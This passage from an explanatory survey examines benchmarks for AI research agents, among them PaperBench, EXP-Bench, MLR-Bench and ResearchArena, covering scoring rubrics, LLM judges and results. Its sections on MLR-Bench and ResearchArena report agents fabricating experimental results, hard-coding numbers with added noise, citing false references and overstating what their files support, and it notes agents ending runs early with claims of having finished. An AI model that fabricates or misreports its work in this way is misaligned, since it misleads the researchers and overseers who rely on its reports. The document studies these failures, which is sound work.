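The scaffold probably accounts for some of the agents' weak performance. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o won far fewer medals with MLAB than with AIDE, but Zhang and colleagues left AIDE out because it suits single-file programs. The best agent gave a tool the wrong arguments in 11.5% of its steps and fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code. Agents also tended to refine their methods for too long, which made the programs longer and slower without a matching improvement in results.

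### Giving the agent a better idea

An agent can do badly on these tasks because its ideas are poor or because it can't make good ideas work. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's own ideas with human ones and also gave it ideas from Chain-of-Ideas, an AI system that arranges research papers into sequences to show how a line of work developed. Chain-of-Ideas ran on OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

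| Task | Own ideas | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Machine unlearning | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| LLM merging | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Next product recommendation | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Temporal action localisation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| **Average** | **5.4** | **3.5** | **7.1** |

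The experiment doesn't support any firm ranking of the three sources of ideas, because the ranking changes with the tasks included. Across all tasks, GPT-4o averages worse with human ideas than with its own, and better with AI ideas. Without rainfall prediction, the result for human ideas reverses, and GPT-4o averages −1.6 with its own ideas, 2.1 with human ideas and 1.7 with AI ideas. Without machine unlearning as well, the averages are 1.7, 1.1 and −0.3, which are all close to zero.

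Human ideas did help in the analysis of repeated attempts, where they raised the chance of at least one success more than AI ideas did. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it closed at least 5% of the gap to the top human entry.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the size of the gains and the other only whether they pass a threshold. In the table, GPT-4o reaches 5 points on two tasks with its own ideas, on three with human ideas and on two with AI ideas. The drop on rainfall prediction lowers the average a lot but doesn't change this count, while the rise on unlearning adds a success.

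Having more ideas to choose from didn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues compared eight attempts at one idea, four attempts at each of two ideas, and two attempts at each of four, and found no significant difference. They think that once an agent has a good idea, further attempts soon stop helping.

The evidence suggests that implementation, not ideation, was holding the agent back. Garikaparthi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they gave an agent a short description of a method that was known to work. But supplying an idea doesn't separate the two stages cleanly. An agent that thinks of its own method may choose one it knows how to program, while a winning competitor's idea may be better but much harder to build. If the agent scores lower with the competitor's idea, it might have failed to build a good idea that a stronger programmer could have used. A cleaner experiment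 would give the same set of human and AI ideas to both the agent and a skilled engineer, to see whether the engineer gets more out of the human ones.

Two failures that Zhang and colleagues examined show why the distinction matters. In machine unlearning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first trained the model to do badly on the photos it was supposed to forget, then retrained it on the rest. Zhang and colleagues think Claude should have pursued both aims at the same time. The first step also pushes the model towards being wrong about the photos, when the goal is for it to behave as if it had never seen them. These flaws were in the method, so better programming would not have fixed them.

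In the LLM merging task, an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini replaced the baseline's average of the models' parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) with the median, and did slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that medians vary more when there are few models to merge. But this task had only two models, and the usual median of two numbers is their average, so the loss may have come from how the code calculated the median. The score alone would not show that the idea could hardly have improved on the baseline.

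### Rated novelty and measured success

Performance scores can't show whether a method is new, so Zhang and colleagues also tried an LLM judge. They had o1 explain the idea behind each program and rate it from 1 to 5 on validity, clarity, rigour, generalisability and innovativeness. They compared these ratings with the programs' performance using Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

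Methods that o1 rated as more innovative were no more likely to work (the correlation between innovativeness and effectiveness was −0.06). The results were similar whether or not o1 was given the code. o1 also often rated agents' methods favourably, although they generally did worse than the baseline on objective measures. Its ratings for different models overlapped so much that they were little use for telling the models apart.

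Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLM ratings alone are not a reliable guide to the real-world value of research. Their data support that for o1's ratings of these programs, but don't show that o1 was bad at recognising novelty, because novel methods don't always outperform standard ones. Even a perfect judge's novelty ratings might not have correlated with performance here, especially since many of the programs performed only about as well as the baseline. The correlation also pools seven quite different tasks, which could hide a relationship within any one of them. Testing how well o1 recognises novelty would require comparing its ratings with human experts' ratings of the same methods.

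## PaperBench and EXP-Bench: tasks made from published papers

PaperBench and EXP-Bench, both from 2025, split a paper's experiments into many small criteria, and an LLM judge checks most of them one at a time. This lets them score some stages of research separately, which the suites covered so far don't do. RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench grade each task by a single measure, such as a running time or an error rate. A single measure can't show whether someone has repeated the work in a typical research paper, because the paper makes several claims and supports each with its own experiments.

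### PaperBench: rebuilding a paper's experiments

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the original authors clarify vague points. It must write all the code for the experiments and a script that runs them. It can browse the internet, but it may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites and gave 10 of the 646 runs a score of zero.

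When the agent finishes, the benchmark copies its work to a fresh machine with one GPU and runs the script there. A result counts as replicated only if this second run produces it. The rerun separates new results from numbers that the agent copied into a file while it was working. A program that simply prints the published numbers might still pass, because the judge doesn't see most of the source code when it checks results. In the 2025 tests, the agents' scripts ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes, with a limit of 12 hours, which suggests that most of them attempted little of the training that the papers describe.

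The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria of three types. The simplified examples below come from a paper on forecasting which examples a language model will forget after an update.

| Type | What the judge checks | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The source code appears to implement a requirement correctly | Code exists to collect a model's answers on a test set and grade them by exact match | 3,674 (44%) |
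| Execution | The script ran a particular step | The script tested the forecasting method without one of its terms in every setup | 4,076 (49%) |
| Result match | The new results agree with the paper's | Removing that term lowers the average score | 566 (7%) |

Result-match criteria alone would be enough to test replication, since replicating a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues included the other two types so that an agent could earn credit for partial progress.

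The number of criteria of each type is a poor measure of how much that type affects the final score. One paper, on neural networks that solve physical equations, has 1,815 of the 4,076 execution criteria. But the final score is an average over the 20 papers, so that paper's 1,963 criteria together count no more than the 69 criteria in the shortest rubric. Within each paper, the rubric's writers weighted the criteria by importance, not difficulty.

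### A small scoring tree

Suppose the bird researcher's paper on rain became a PaperBench task. Its rubric might have one branch for the method, with a weight of 1, and another for the main comparison, with a weight of 3.

| Branch | Criterion | Type | Weight in branch | Outcome | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (1) | Code mixes recorded rain into the training clips | Code development | 1 | Pass | 6.25% |
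| Method (1) | Code matches the rain's loudness to each call | Code development | 3 | Fail | 18.75% |
| Comparison (3) | Code trains all three programs | Code development | 1 | Pass | 18.75% |
| Comparison (3) | All fifteen training runs finish | Execution | 1 | Pass | 18.75% |
| Comparison (3) | Rain recovers more accuracy than plain static | Result match | 2 | Fail | 37.5% |

Each branch's score is the weighted average of its criteria. The method branch scores 1/4 = 0.25, and the comparison branch scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The same rule then combines the branches:

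score = (1 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.4375, or about 44%

If the agent had left out the script that runs everything, it would have failed every execution and result-match criterion, and its score would have dropped to 25%.

Rain at the wrong loudness could drown out the calls and spoil the training, so the agent's two failures may come from one mistake. If so, the agent loses marks for that mistake twice. Starace and colleagues note that their rubrics list steps in order but don't specify which criteria depend on which.

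PaperBench wrote each rubric with one of the paper's original authors, which took weeks per paper. Grading a submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so an LLM judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini does it for about $66. On attempts that people had also graded, the judge graded about 83% of the criteria correctly, compared with 48% for random guessing. Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but a consistently generous judge would raise every score.

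### The 2025 results

In the main 2025 tests, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Most models stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold called IterativeAgent, which prevents the agent from ending its run early and prompts it to work in small steps. o1's score rose to 24.4%, while Claude's fell to 16.1%, so which of the two models scored higher depended on the scaffold.

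Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning also attempted some of the papers. Three people tried each paper for a week, and only the one who had made the most progress continued. On three papers, these best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the people, who could use AI assistants and whose score is the best of three attempts.

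All of these models are now far out of date, but the human result still helps in interpreting scores. Capable researchers scored well below 100% in 48 hours, so an agent could outdo them with a score of 50%. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or has bugs.

### Code-Dev, and what 93.0% covers

Running o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000, not including grading. Starace and colleagues therefore also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the rerun and grades only the code-development criteria. It doesn't need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

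In the bird example, the method branch would still score 0.25, but the comparison branch would score 1 because the work passes the only criterion left in that branch. If the branches keep their weights, the total is (1 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/4, or about 81%, compared with 44% for the same work on the full test. The total would still be 81% if the code crashed when run.

For o1, scores on Code-Dev and on the full test had a correlation of 0.48, so differences in Code-Dev scores account for only about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in full scores. Starace and colleagues call the relationship weak and recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy, preliminary indication.

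By August 2026, scores on Code-Dev were close to the maximum. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. Qwen's results table labels the row "PaperBench", but a note underneath specifies Code-Dev. In the ARE-bench paper, Lin and colleagues cite the 93.0% as a near-perfect score on a test that doesn't cover execution or results.

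Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0% measures only implementation. The PhDs' 41.4% also measures whether their code ran and whether it produced the right results, so the two scores can't be used to compare how well they replicate papers.

The improvement in implementation is still large. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev in 2025 with the scaffold that suited it best, while Qwen used the simpler one. Part of the increase may come from the change of judge, since Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6 instead of o3-mini. Newer models may also have seen the papers' code in training, because the papers date from 2024 and code for almost all of them is online. Starace and colleagues warned that this could inflate future scores.

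It isn't possible to convert Code-Dev scores into full ones. Starace and colleagues fitted a line to o1's results:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

For o1, which scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, the line gives 24.5%, almost exactly its real score. For a Code-Dev score of 93.0%, it gives 47%, but there is no reason to trust that figure, because a newer model may be much better than o1 at getting its code to run.

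A judge that reads code without running it can also miss mistakes. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) cites a finding by Baumgärtner and Gurevych that even strong LLM judges detect only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. A PaperBench judge has an easier task because each criterion specifies what to look for, but it could still pass code with a subtle error.

Reading the code as well as running it can catch faults that running it alone could miss, though. Hu and colleagues describe generated programs that run without errors and give plausible results but replace the paper's algorithm with a generic one, or change the quantity that training minimises. Their system, ReproAgent, turns the paper into a list of requirements and checks the code against them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 73.7% on Code-Dev. This approach suits the benchmark, whose hidden rubric is also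 a list of requirements. Qwen's later results are higher with a scaffold that neither lists requirements nor checks code against them, so better models seem to have made up for much of what ReproAgent adds.

Papers don't always make clear which version of PaperBench they used. The abstract of *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports that giving agents a library of related techniques and code raised PaperBench scores by 10.9 points. The experiments used the Code-Dev version on five papers and counted the best of three attempts.

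### Full replications in 2026

Researchers still run the full test. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) covers full runs with Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists a ten-paper version among its tests of AI self-improvement. PaperBench's rules don't limit time or computing power, so scores from different groups are hard to compare. For example, *CLEAR* (2026) allows 24 hours per paper on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, while the agents in 2025 had 12 hours on a smaller one.

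A benchmark from outside machine learning shows that even recent models can get substantial partial credit without completely replicating a paper. UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) has 93 tasks from published papers in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics. It reruns every submission and gives credit only for evidence that the rerun produces, not for code that merely looks right. Ten agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had average scores between 27.5% and 59.1%. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent got more than 90% of the marks, and the most successful agent did so on only 13. The agents often set up and ran the simulations well but failed to show that the results supported the paper's claim.

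These tasks require specialised scientific software, so the same models would probably do better on machine learning papers. But the results suggest that an agent with a near-perfect Code-Dev score may still be unable to finish the replication.

### How much research does a replication involve?

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that replicating a paper has more in common with open-ended research than with engineering, because a paper leaves out much of the work behind it. Although the replicator knows the question, the method, the experiments and the answer before starting, they still have to guess the missing details, test those guesses and revise them.

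This argument applies only partly to PaperBench. Its addenda answer many questions that a replicator would otherwise have to investigate, and Starace and colleagues excluded papers that lacked enough detail to replicate. Both decisions make the grading fairer but remove some of the uncertainty that makes replication resemble research.

Falck and colleagues add uncertainty instead. Each of their 310 tasks hides one figure from a paper and gives the agent an hour and a seventh of a GPU to recreate it. When the original experiment is too big, the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim. In the bird example, dropping the program trained on plain static would save a third of the training time, but the results could no longer show that rain in particular made the difference. Running each program three times instead of five would be a better way to save time. The judge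 scores whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, so these tasks test experiment design.

Falck and colleagues also trained a small model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent built on GPT-5.5. On 60% of tasks from fields it had not trained on, Faraday did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 working without it. If only coding skill mattered, a much smaller model shouldn't have been able to help. The LLM judge that scored these attempts also provided Faraday's training signal, which could have favoured Faraday, but human experts agreed with the judge in cases where it rated Faraday higher.

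*RECLAIM* (2026), another replication benchmark, gives the agent the materials released with the paper and the result to match, but not the settings that produced it. At the end, the agent must state whether it believes the result reproduced, and an auditor grades that judgement along with the rest of the run. PaperBench doesn't require such a judgement. Its result-match criteria treat the published finding as correct, so an agent that carefully showed a finding to be false would lose marks.

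### EXP-Bench: the question without the answer

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks made from 51 papers presented in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two other leading machine learning conferences. For each task, the agent receives a research question from the paper, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with important scripts and instructions removed. The study's detailed design, the missing code and the conclusion are hidden from the agent, which may not open the paper.

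For one question, the expected conclusion compares two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and Q-learning, on training time and score. To answer a question like this, the agent must decide what to vary, what to keep constant and which steps to follow. It then completes the code, runs the experiment and writes a conclusion.

Kon and colleagues could build so many tasks because they automated most of the process. A language model extracted questions and answers from each paper, and an agent searched the paper's code for the scripts that produced those answers. When the agent found the scripts, the software ran them and compared the output with the paper. A person then checked the finished task. This takes much less work than writing rubrics with the original authors, but nobody who worked on the original study confirms that the extracted design captures what mattered.

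EXP-Bench first checks the agent's log for cheating, such as opening the paper, retrieving the missing scripts from an older version of the code or making up data. An LLM judge then compares three parts of the work with the hidden solution. The design score is the share of design criteria met, the implementation score is the share of required code components included, and the conclusion score reflects whether the agent's answer was correct. For execution, the benchmark runs the code in a clean environment to see whether it works and produces the expected output. Kon and colleagues did this for only some of the tasks because it takes a long time.

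The table gives results for five of the seven agents. OpenHands is a scaffold for coding agents, and IterativeAgent is the scaffold from PaperBench.

| Agent | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Fully correct, including execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 0.5% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
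| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 26.2% | 9.3% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.4% | 20.6% | 25.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek R1 | 6.8% | 10.0% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The drop from about 20% to 0.5% is partly due to a change of measure. The design and implementation scores give partial credit, so an agent could score 35% on implementation without getting the code for any task completely right, whereas the last column counts only tasks with no mistakes. Agents also had at most 40 minutes per task, which is short for a complete experiment, although Kon and colleagues found little connection between running time and performance.

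The agent with o3-mini had the best conclusion score, although only 15.0% of its code passed the execution check. Kon and colleagues found that agents using OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running the experiment. Some questions may be easy to guess, and some of the findings may have been in the model's training data. A correct conclusion is therefore weak evidence of good analysis unless the experiment was also sound. Kon and colleagues recommend combined scores for this reason. On tasks where they checked execution, the average score was 20.6% with only the cheating check applied. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, 0.4% when the implementation did too, and 0.2% when the code also had to run.

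### What went wrong in EXP-Bench

Kon and colleagues collected 3,238 observations about the agents' errors and grouped them into 361 types. These are some of the most common:

| Phase | Failure | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Incomplete or misclassified variables | 16.05% |
| Design | Irrelevant additions to the procedure | 7.62% |
| Implementation | Missing essential components | 39.71% |
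| Execution | Errors in the software environment | 29.38% |
| Execution | Script and file errors | 23.84% |
| Conclusion | Missing content | 26.18% |
| Conclusion | Incorrect interpretation | 19.66% |

These percentages add up to more than 160%, so they can't be shares of all failures. Each is most likely a share of the failures within its own phase, with missing components accounting for 39.71% of implementation failures and script and file errors for 23.84% of execution failures. If so, the table shows which errors were common within each phase but not which phase had the most failures, and the 39.71% doesn't mean that implementation was the agents' main weakness.

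Many of the agents' execution failures came from missing standard software libraries, unrecognised model names or missing files, rather than from poor scientific judgement.

The judge compares each plan with the published one, so the design score measures similarity to one good design, and an agent with a different good design could lose marks. For example, the design failures listed as "irrelevant additions" include adding ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that wasn't in the published design. An addition like this is sometimes unnecessary, but it can also be a sensible comparison that the researchers didn't think of.

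*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports large gains on tests that researchers reran with later models, but newer results for the full EXP-Bench are hard to find. In *PersonaScienceBench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test 2026 models on only the design part of 40 EXP-Bench tasks, and they average the results with those from four other benchmarks.

### Borrowed questions

The table codes the two benchmarks by the same rule as before, with a separate column for Code-Dev.

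| Stage | PaperBench | PaperBench Code-Dev | EXP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied: the question and the general approach |
| Literature review | – | – | – |
| Method ideation | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied in outline |
| Experiment design | Mostly supplied, partly exercised: the agent fills in missing details | Mostly supplied, partly exercised | Partly supplied, partly scored |
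| Implementation | Scored | Scored | Scored, from incomplete code |
| Execution | Scored | – | Scored |
| Analysis | Mostly supplied: the paper gives the findings | Supplied | Scored, through the conclusion |
| Reporting | – | – | – |

PaperBench is the harder test of implementation because the agent starts with no code. Kon and colleagues describe it as a test of well-defined steps such as running documented scripts, but this understates its difficulty, since the agent has to write those scripts. EXP-Bench tests more of the reasoning involved in an experiment because it withholds the design and findings, which PaperBench provides.

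In both benchmarks, human authors chose the question, and peer reviewers judged the resulting paper good enough to publish. Kon and colleagues acknowledge that EXP-Bench doesn't fully capture some stages of research, including identifying gaps in the literature and "the initial unstructured ideation of research questions."

Using published papers also filters out most of the questions that researchers consider. PaperBench further excluded papers that were purely theoretical, needed several linked machines or depended on people to label data. EXP-Bench favoured papers with many citations and popular code. Someone has already shown that the remaining questions are answerable, interesting and practical to study. The bird researcher had to decide which of three faults in her program to work on. A task made from her paper would contain only the rain problem, so the agent would not know about the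 other two.

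## MLR-Bench and idea benchmarks: grading proposals and finished papers

MLR-Bench (a different benchmark from MLRC-Bench) gives an agent only a theme. The agent has to think of its own project, run the experiments and write a paper. PaperBench and EXP-Bench, by contrast, give the agent a question that human researchers have already answered. Since MLR-Bench has no published answer to compare the paper with, LLM judges grade it much as conference reviewers would, and the reliability of the scores depends on the judges.

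### From a workshop theme to a paper

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has 201 tasks built from workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. A workshop is a small meeting on one theme. Each task is the overview and list of suitable topics that the workshop's organisers published.

MLR-Bench divides the work into four steps. The agent first writes an idea of at most 200 words, with a title, a motivation and a description of the project. It then expands the idea into a proposal of about 2,000 words, runs the experiments, and writes the paper. In the end-to-end version, one model writes the idea, the proposal and the paper, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs the experiments. In the stepwise version, each step starts from a randomly chosen output of the previous step, so a model may write a proposal for another model's idea.

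MLR-Bench tests idea generation and proposal writing on all 201 of its tasks. It tests experiments, paper writing and whole projects on only ten tasks, which Chen and colleagues picked by hand from ICLR 2025 workshops. Most of the ten concern trustworthy AI.

### What the workshop leaves to the agent

One of the ten comes from a workshop on building trust in language models. The organisers explain that many industries are adopting these models and that people worry about their safety and trustworthiness, then list eight broad areas, including explainability, guardrails, and error detection and correction. The agent's instructions are to focus on one topic. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the model proposes TrustPath, which checks a language model's answers and shows users suspected errors with confidence scores and suggested corrections.

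The organisers did the first part of problem selection by deciding that trust matters and naming areas worth studying. The model's topic is the last area on their list, almost word for word. But the model still had to identify what was wrong with existing error detection, and the problem it gave was that current methods don't show users when and why a model might be mistaken. The bird researcher would likewise have had to find the rain problem herself if she had started from a workshop on identifying animals by sound. None of the suites covered so far requires this kind of choice.

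The idea includes less framing. TrustPath is meant to improve accuracy and build trust, but the idea doesn't define trust or specify a result that would count against the system. The 200-word format doesn't require either. The proposal must include an experimental design and evaluation metrics, so the agent has to do some of the framing there.

MLR-Agent, the benchmark's scaffold, uses a second model to search for related papers, but only after the agent has written its idea. The agent therefore chooses a problem from memory, without checking whether someone has already solved it. The judge rates how significant the idea is, which partly grades the choice of problem. It also rates how well the idea fits the workshop, so an agent would lose marks for choosing a more important problem outside the theme.

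### Two judges and their scores

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each grade every output from 1 to 10, and the benchmark averages their scores. They judge ideas on consistency with the task, clarity, novelty, feasibility and significance, and proposals on the same criteria plus soundness. For experiments, they read the execution log and check whether the work is complete, sound and insightful. Each model gives the overall score separately instead of averaging its other scores, and a single serious weakness can lower it.

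| Step | Tasks | Models tested | Overall score, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 201 | 6 | 7.68–8.11 |
| Proposal | 201 | 6 | 7.50–8.17 |
| Experiments | 10 | 1 | At most 7.0 from either judge |
| Paper writing | 10 | 3 | 5.90–6.60 |
| Whole project | 10 | 3 | 3.75–4.70 |

The models date from early 2025, so their scores are out of date. A more lasting problem is that the grades for ideas and proposals barely differ between models. Ministral-8B, which is far smaller than most of the other models, came within half a point of the best idea score. The Claude judge gave an overall score of 8 to all 201 proposals by o4-mini and all 201 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these scores can't show which of those proposals are worth carrying out.

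When Chen and colleagues compared whole projects by MLR-Agent and AI Scientist V2, another system that writes complete papers, the two judges ranked the systems in opposite order. The Gemini judge scored AI Scientist V2 higher, by 5.0 to 2.2, while the Claude judge scored MLR-Agent higher, by 5.7 to 3.5. AI Scientist V2 averaged slightly higher, by 4.25 to 3.95. The same Claude model had run MLR-Agent's experiments, so it may have given higher scores to work like its own, though a comparison of two systems can't establish that.

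To compare the LLM judges with human reviewers, Chen and colleagues recruited ten researchers who had reviewed for major conferences. Two of them graded each finished paper using the same rubric as the LLM judges. The gap between LLM and human scores was not significantly larger than the gap between two humans on any of the five criteria. Chen and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges agree well with human reviewers.

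That conclusion is too strong. A test on a small set of papers can easily miss a real difference, and when two humans disagree widely, a judge can disagree with them just as widely and still pass. The check also covered only finished papers, so it doesn't support the high scores that the judges gave to ideas and proposals.

### Invented results in eight of ten tasks

The best-known finding from MLR-Bench is that coding agents produce fabricated or unvalidated results about 80% of the time. This figure comes from the ten hand-picked tasks, in eight of which Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. Even if the ten tasks had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%.

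According to the logs, when an experiment crashed or a dependency was missing, the agent often generated plausible numbers and carried on, although its instructions explicitly forbade fake data. Human reviewers caught some cases from the papers alone. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The LLM judges caught more because they inspected the code. Later evaluations have found similar behaviour. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that most of the 114 integrity failures in *Into the Unknown* involved work that agents never did or numbers that contradicted their records.

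Given this finding, a good paper-writing score means little unless someone has also checked the experiments. Two of the four criteria for that step are clarity and completeness, and a model can meet both while describing invented results. Still, the step tests reporting, a research stage that the earlier suites don't grade at all.

### ResearchArena: starting from the name of a field

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind MLRC-Bench) gave agents even less to start with. In their setup, ResearchArena, the agent is given one of 13 fields of computer science, such as computer vision or operating system design. It then finds a problem, runs experiments and writes a paper. Three agents made three attempts at each field, producing 117 papers for about $9 each.

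The agents also receive short guidelines that advise them to read the newest papers first, look for gaps in the "limitations" sections, and preferably start from a problem instead of a technique. They must state a testable hypothesis and what would confirm or refute it. Even with this general advice, the agents do more of the problem selection and framing themselves than in MLR-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the papers in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic system, read only the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the human authors examined each paper together with its files.

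| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs (0–10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judged by the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked as good as people's. The same automatic reviewer gave human papers submitted to ICLR 2025 an average score of 5.42, weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. But the reviewer was poor at telling good papers from bad. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones, while the automatic reviewer's scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25. Zhang and colleagues judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 52% of the papers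 that the conference rejected.

Every agent's score fell when reviewers could see the files. Access to the files probably explains part of the drop, but the reviewers also changed, and some were much harsher than others. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69. That 2.8-point gap is more than three times the largest drop in the table. Having the same reviewers grade each paper with and without the files would isolate the effect of access.

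The human audit is better evidence, because anyone can compare a number in a paper with the file it came from. One Kimi Code program hard-coded its benchmark results and added random variation to make them look like separate runs. In a paper on compilers, Claude Code claimed to cover 87 test programs, but the files supported only 20. The reviewers with file access still gave that paper 5.33, above Claude Code's average, so access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that the score will reflect it.

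Codex fabricated the least, but it often ran small pilot studies that couldn't support a broad conclusion. More computing power didn't help it. When Zhang and colleagues reran eight fields on eight faster GPUs, its average score from the reviewers with file access fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

Fabrication rates differ enough between these agents to show that fabrication isn't a fixed property of AI research, and newer agents have since replaced them. The 80% from MLR-Bench and the 5% to 77% here are based on different definitions of fabrication, so they don't form a trend.

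ResearchArena provides less evidence on whether the agents chose good problems. Its guidelines include a researcher's advice that choosing the right problem matters more than raw skill, but the human audit left out novelty because it is subjective. Only the automatic reviewers judged whether the questions were new or important. The list of papers gives some reason to doubt that they were new. Two of Claude Code's three attempts at compiler optimisation produced papers called ShapleyPass, on closely related questions. In data cleaning, it wrote a paper very similar to an existing one, ShapleyPipe, without citing it.

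| Stage | MLR-Bench, in the trust workshop | ResearchArena |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Partly supplied, partly scored: the theme is set, and judges rate significance | Field supplied, the rest scored through the paper's significance |
| Problem framing | Exercised | Exercised, with a required hypothesis and success criteria |
| Literature review | Supplied by a second model | Scored, through the references |
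| Method ideation | Scored | Scored, through novelty |
| Experiment design | Scored, in the proposal | Scored, through experimental rigour |
| Implementation, execution and analysis | Scored together | Scored, partly by checking the files |
| Reporting | Scored | Scored |

"Scored" overstates how well both columns test problem selection. The judges grade the problem and the proposed method together, so a clever method for a dull problem can get the same mark as a plain method for an important one.

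### Grading ideas without running them

Experiments are slow and expensive, so several benchmarks test only idea generation. Most of them take a published paper, give the model some of the material that led to it, and check how close the model's idea comes to the paper's.

IdeaBench does this in biomedicine. It gives the model the abstracts of papers that the target paper cites. The benchmark measures how similar the generated ideas are to the target's abstract, then ranks them against the target paper's own idea for novelty and feasibility (*AgentPanel*, 2026).

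*AI Idea Bench 2025* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to 3,495 AI papers published after October 3, 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. For each target paper, the model receives an anonymised topic and five papers that inspired it. A judge compares the model's ideas with the target's motivation and experimental plan on a scale from 0 to 5. The four systems tested all scored at least 4.97 for staying on topic, so they barely differed on that measure. They scored between 2.44 and 3.59 for matching the motivation, and the three that produced experimental plans scored between 2.02 and 2.73 for matching the target's plan.

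In a second test, the judge picks which of four papers an idea most resembles, and a batch of ideas counts as a success if the judge picks the target paper for at least one of them. Success rates for motivation were between 51% and 61%. These figures are hard to interpret without the batch size, because with three ideas per batch, picking at random would succeed 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues also score novelty with a formula:

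novelty = (1 + CD) × C / (1 + HD)

HD is the idea's distance from papers published before the cutoff date, CD is its distance from later papers, and C is the number of citations those later papers received. As printed, the formula gives an idea a lower novelty score the further it is from earlier work. With CD = 0.5 and C = 10, an idea with HD = 0.2 scores 12.5, and one with HD = 0.8 scores 8.3. Either the formula swaps the two distances, or "distance" here means similarity.

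*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides discovery into finding inspirations, combining them into a hypothesis, and ranking the hypotheses. It uses 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, which range from chemistry to law but don't include computer science. The model gets the research question and a survey of the background. In the first test, it has to pick out from 75 candidates the papers that inspired the real hypothesis. When GPT-4o could pick only three, those three included a given inspiration 45.7% of the time, compared with 4% for random picks.

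Liu and colleagues argue that a model that solved all three sub-tasks perfectly would have solved discovery as a whole. This is true only if asking the research question doesn't count as part of discovery.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What judges compare the idea with | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
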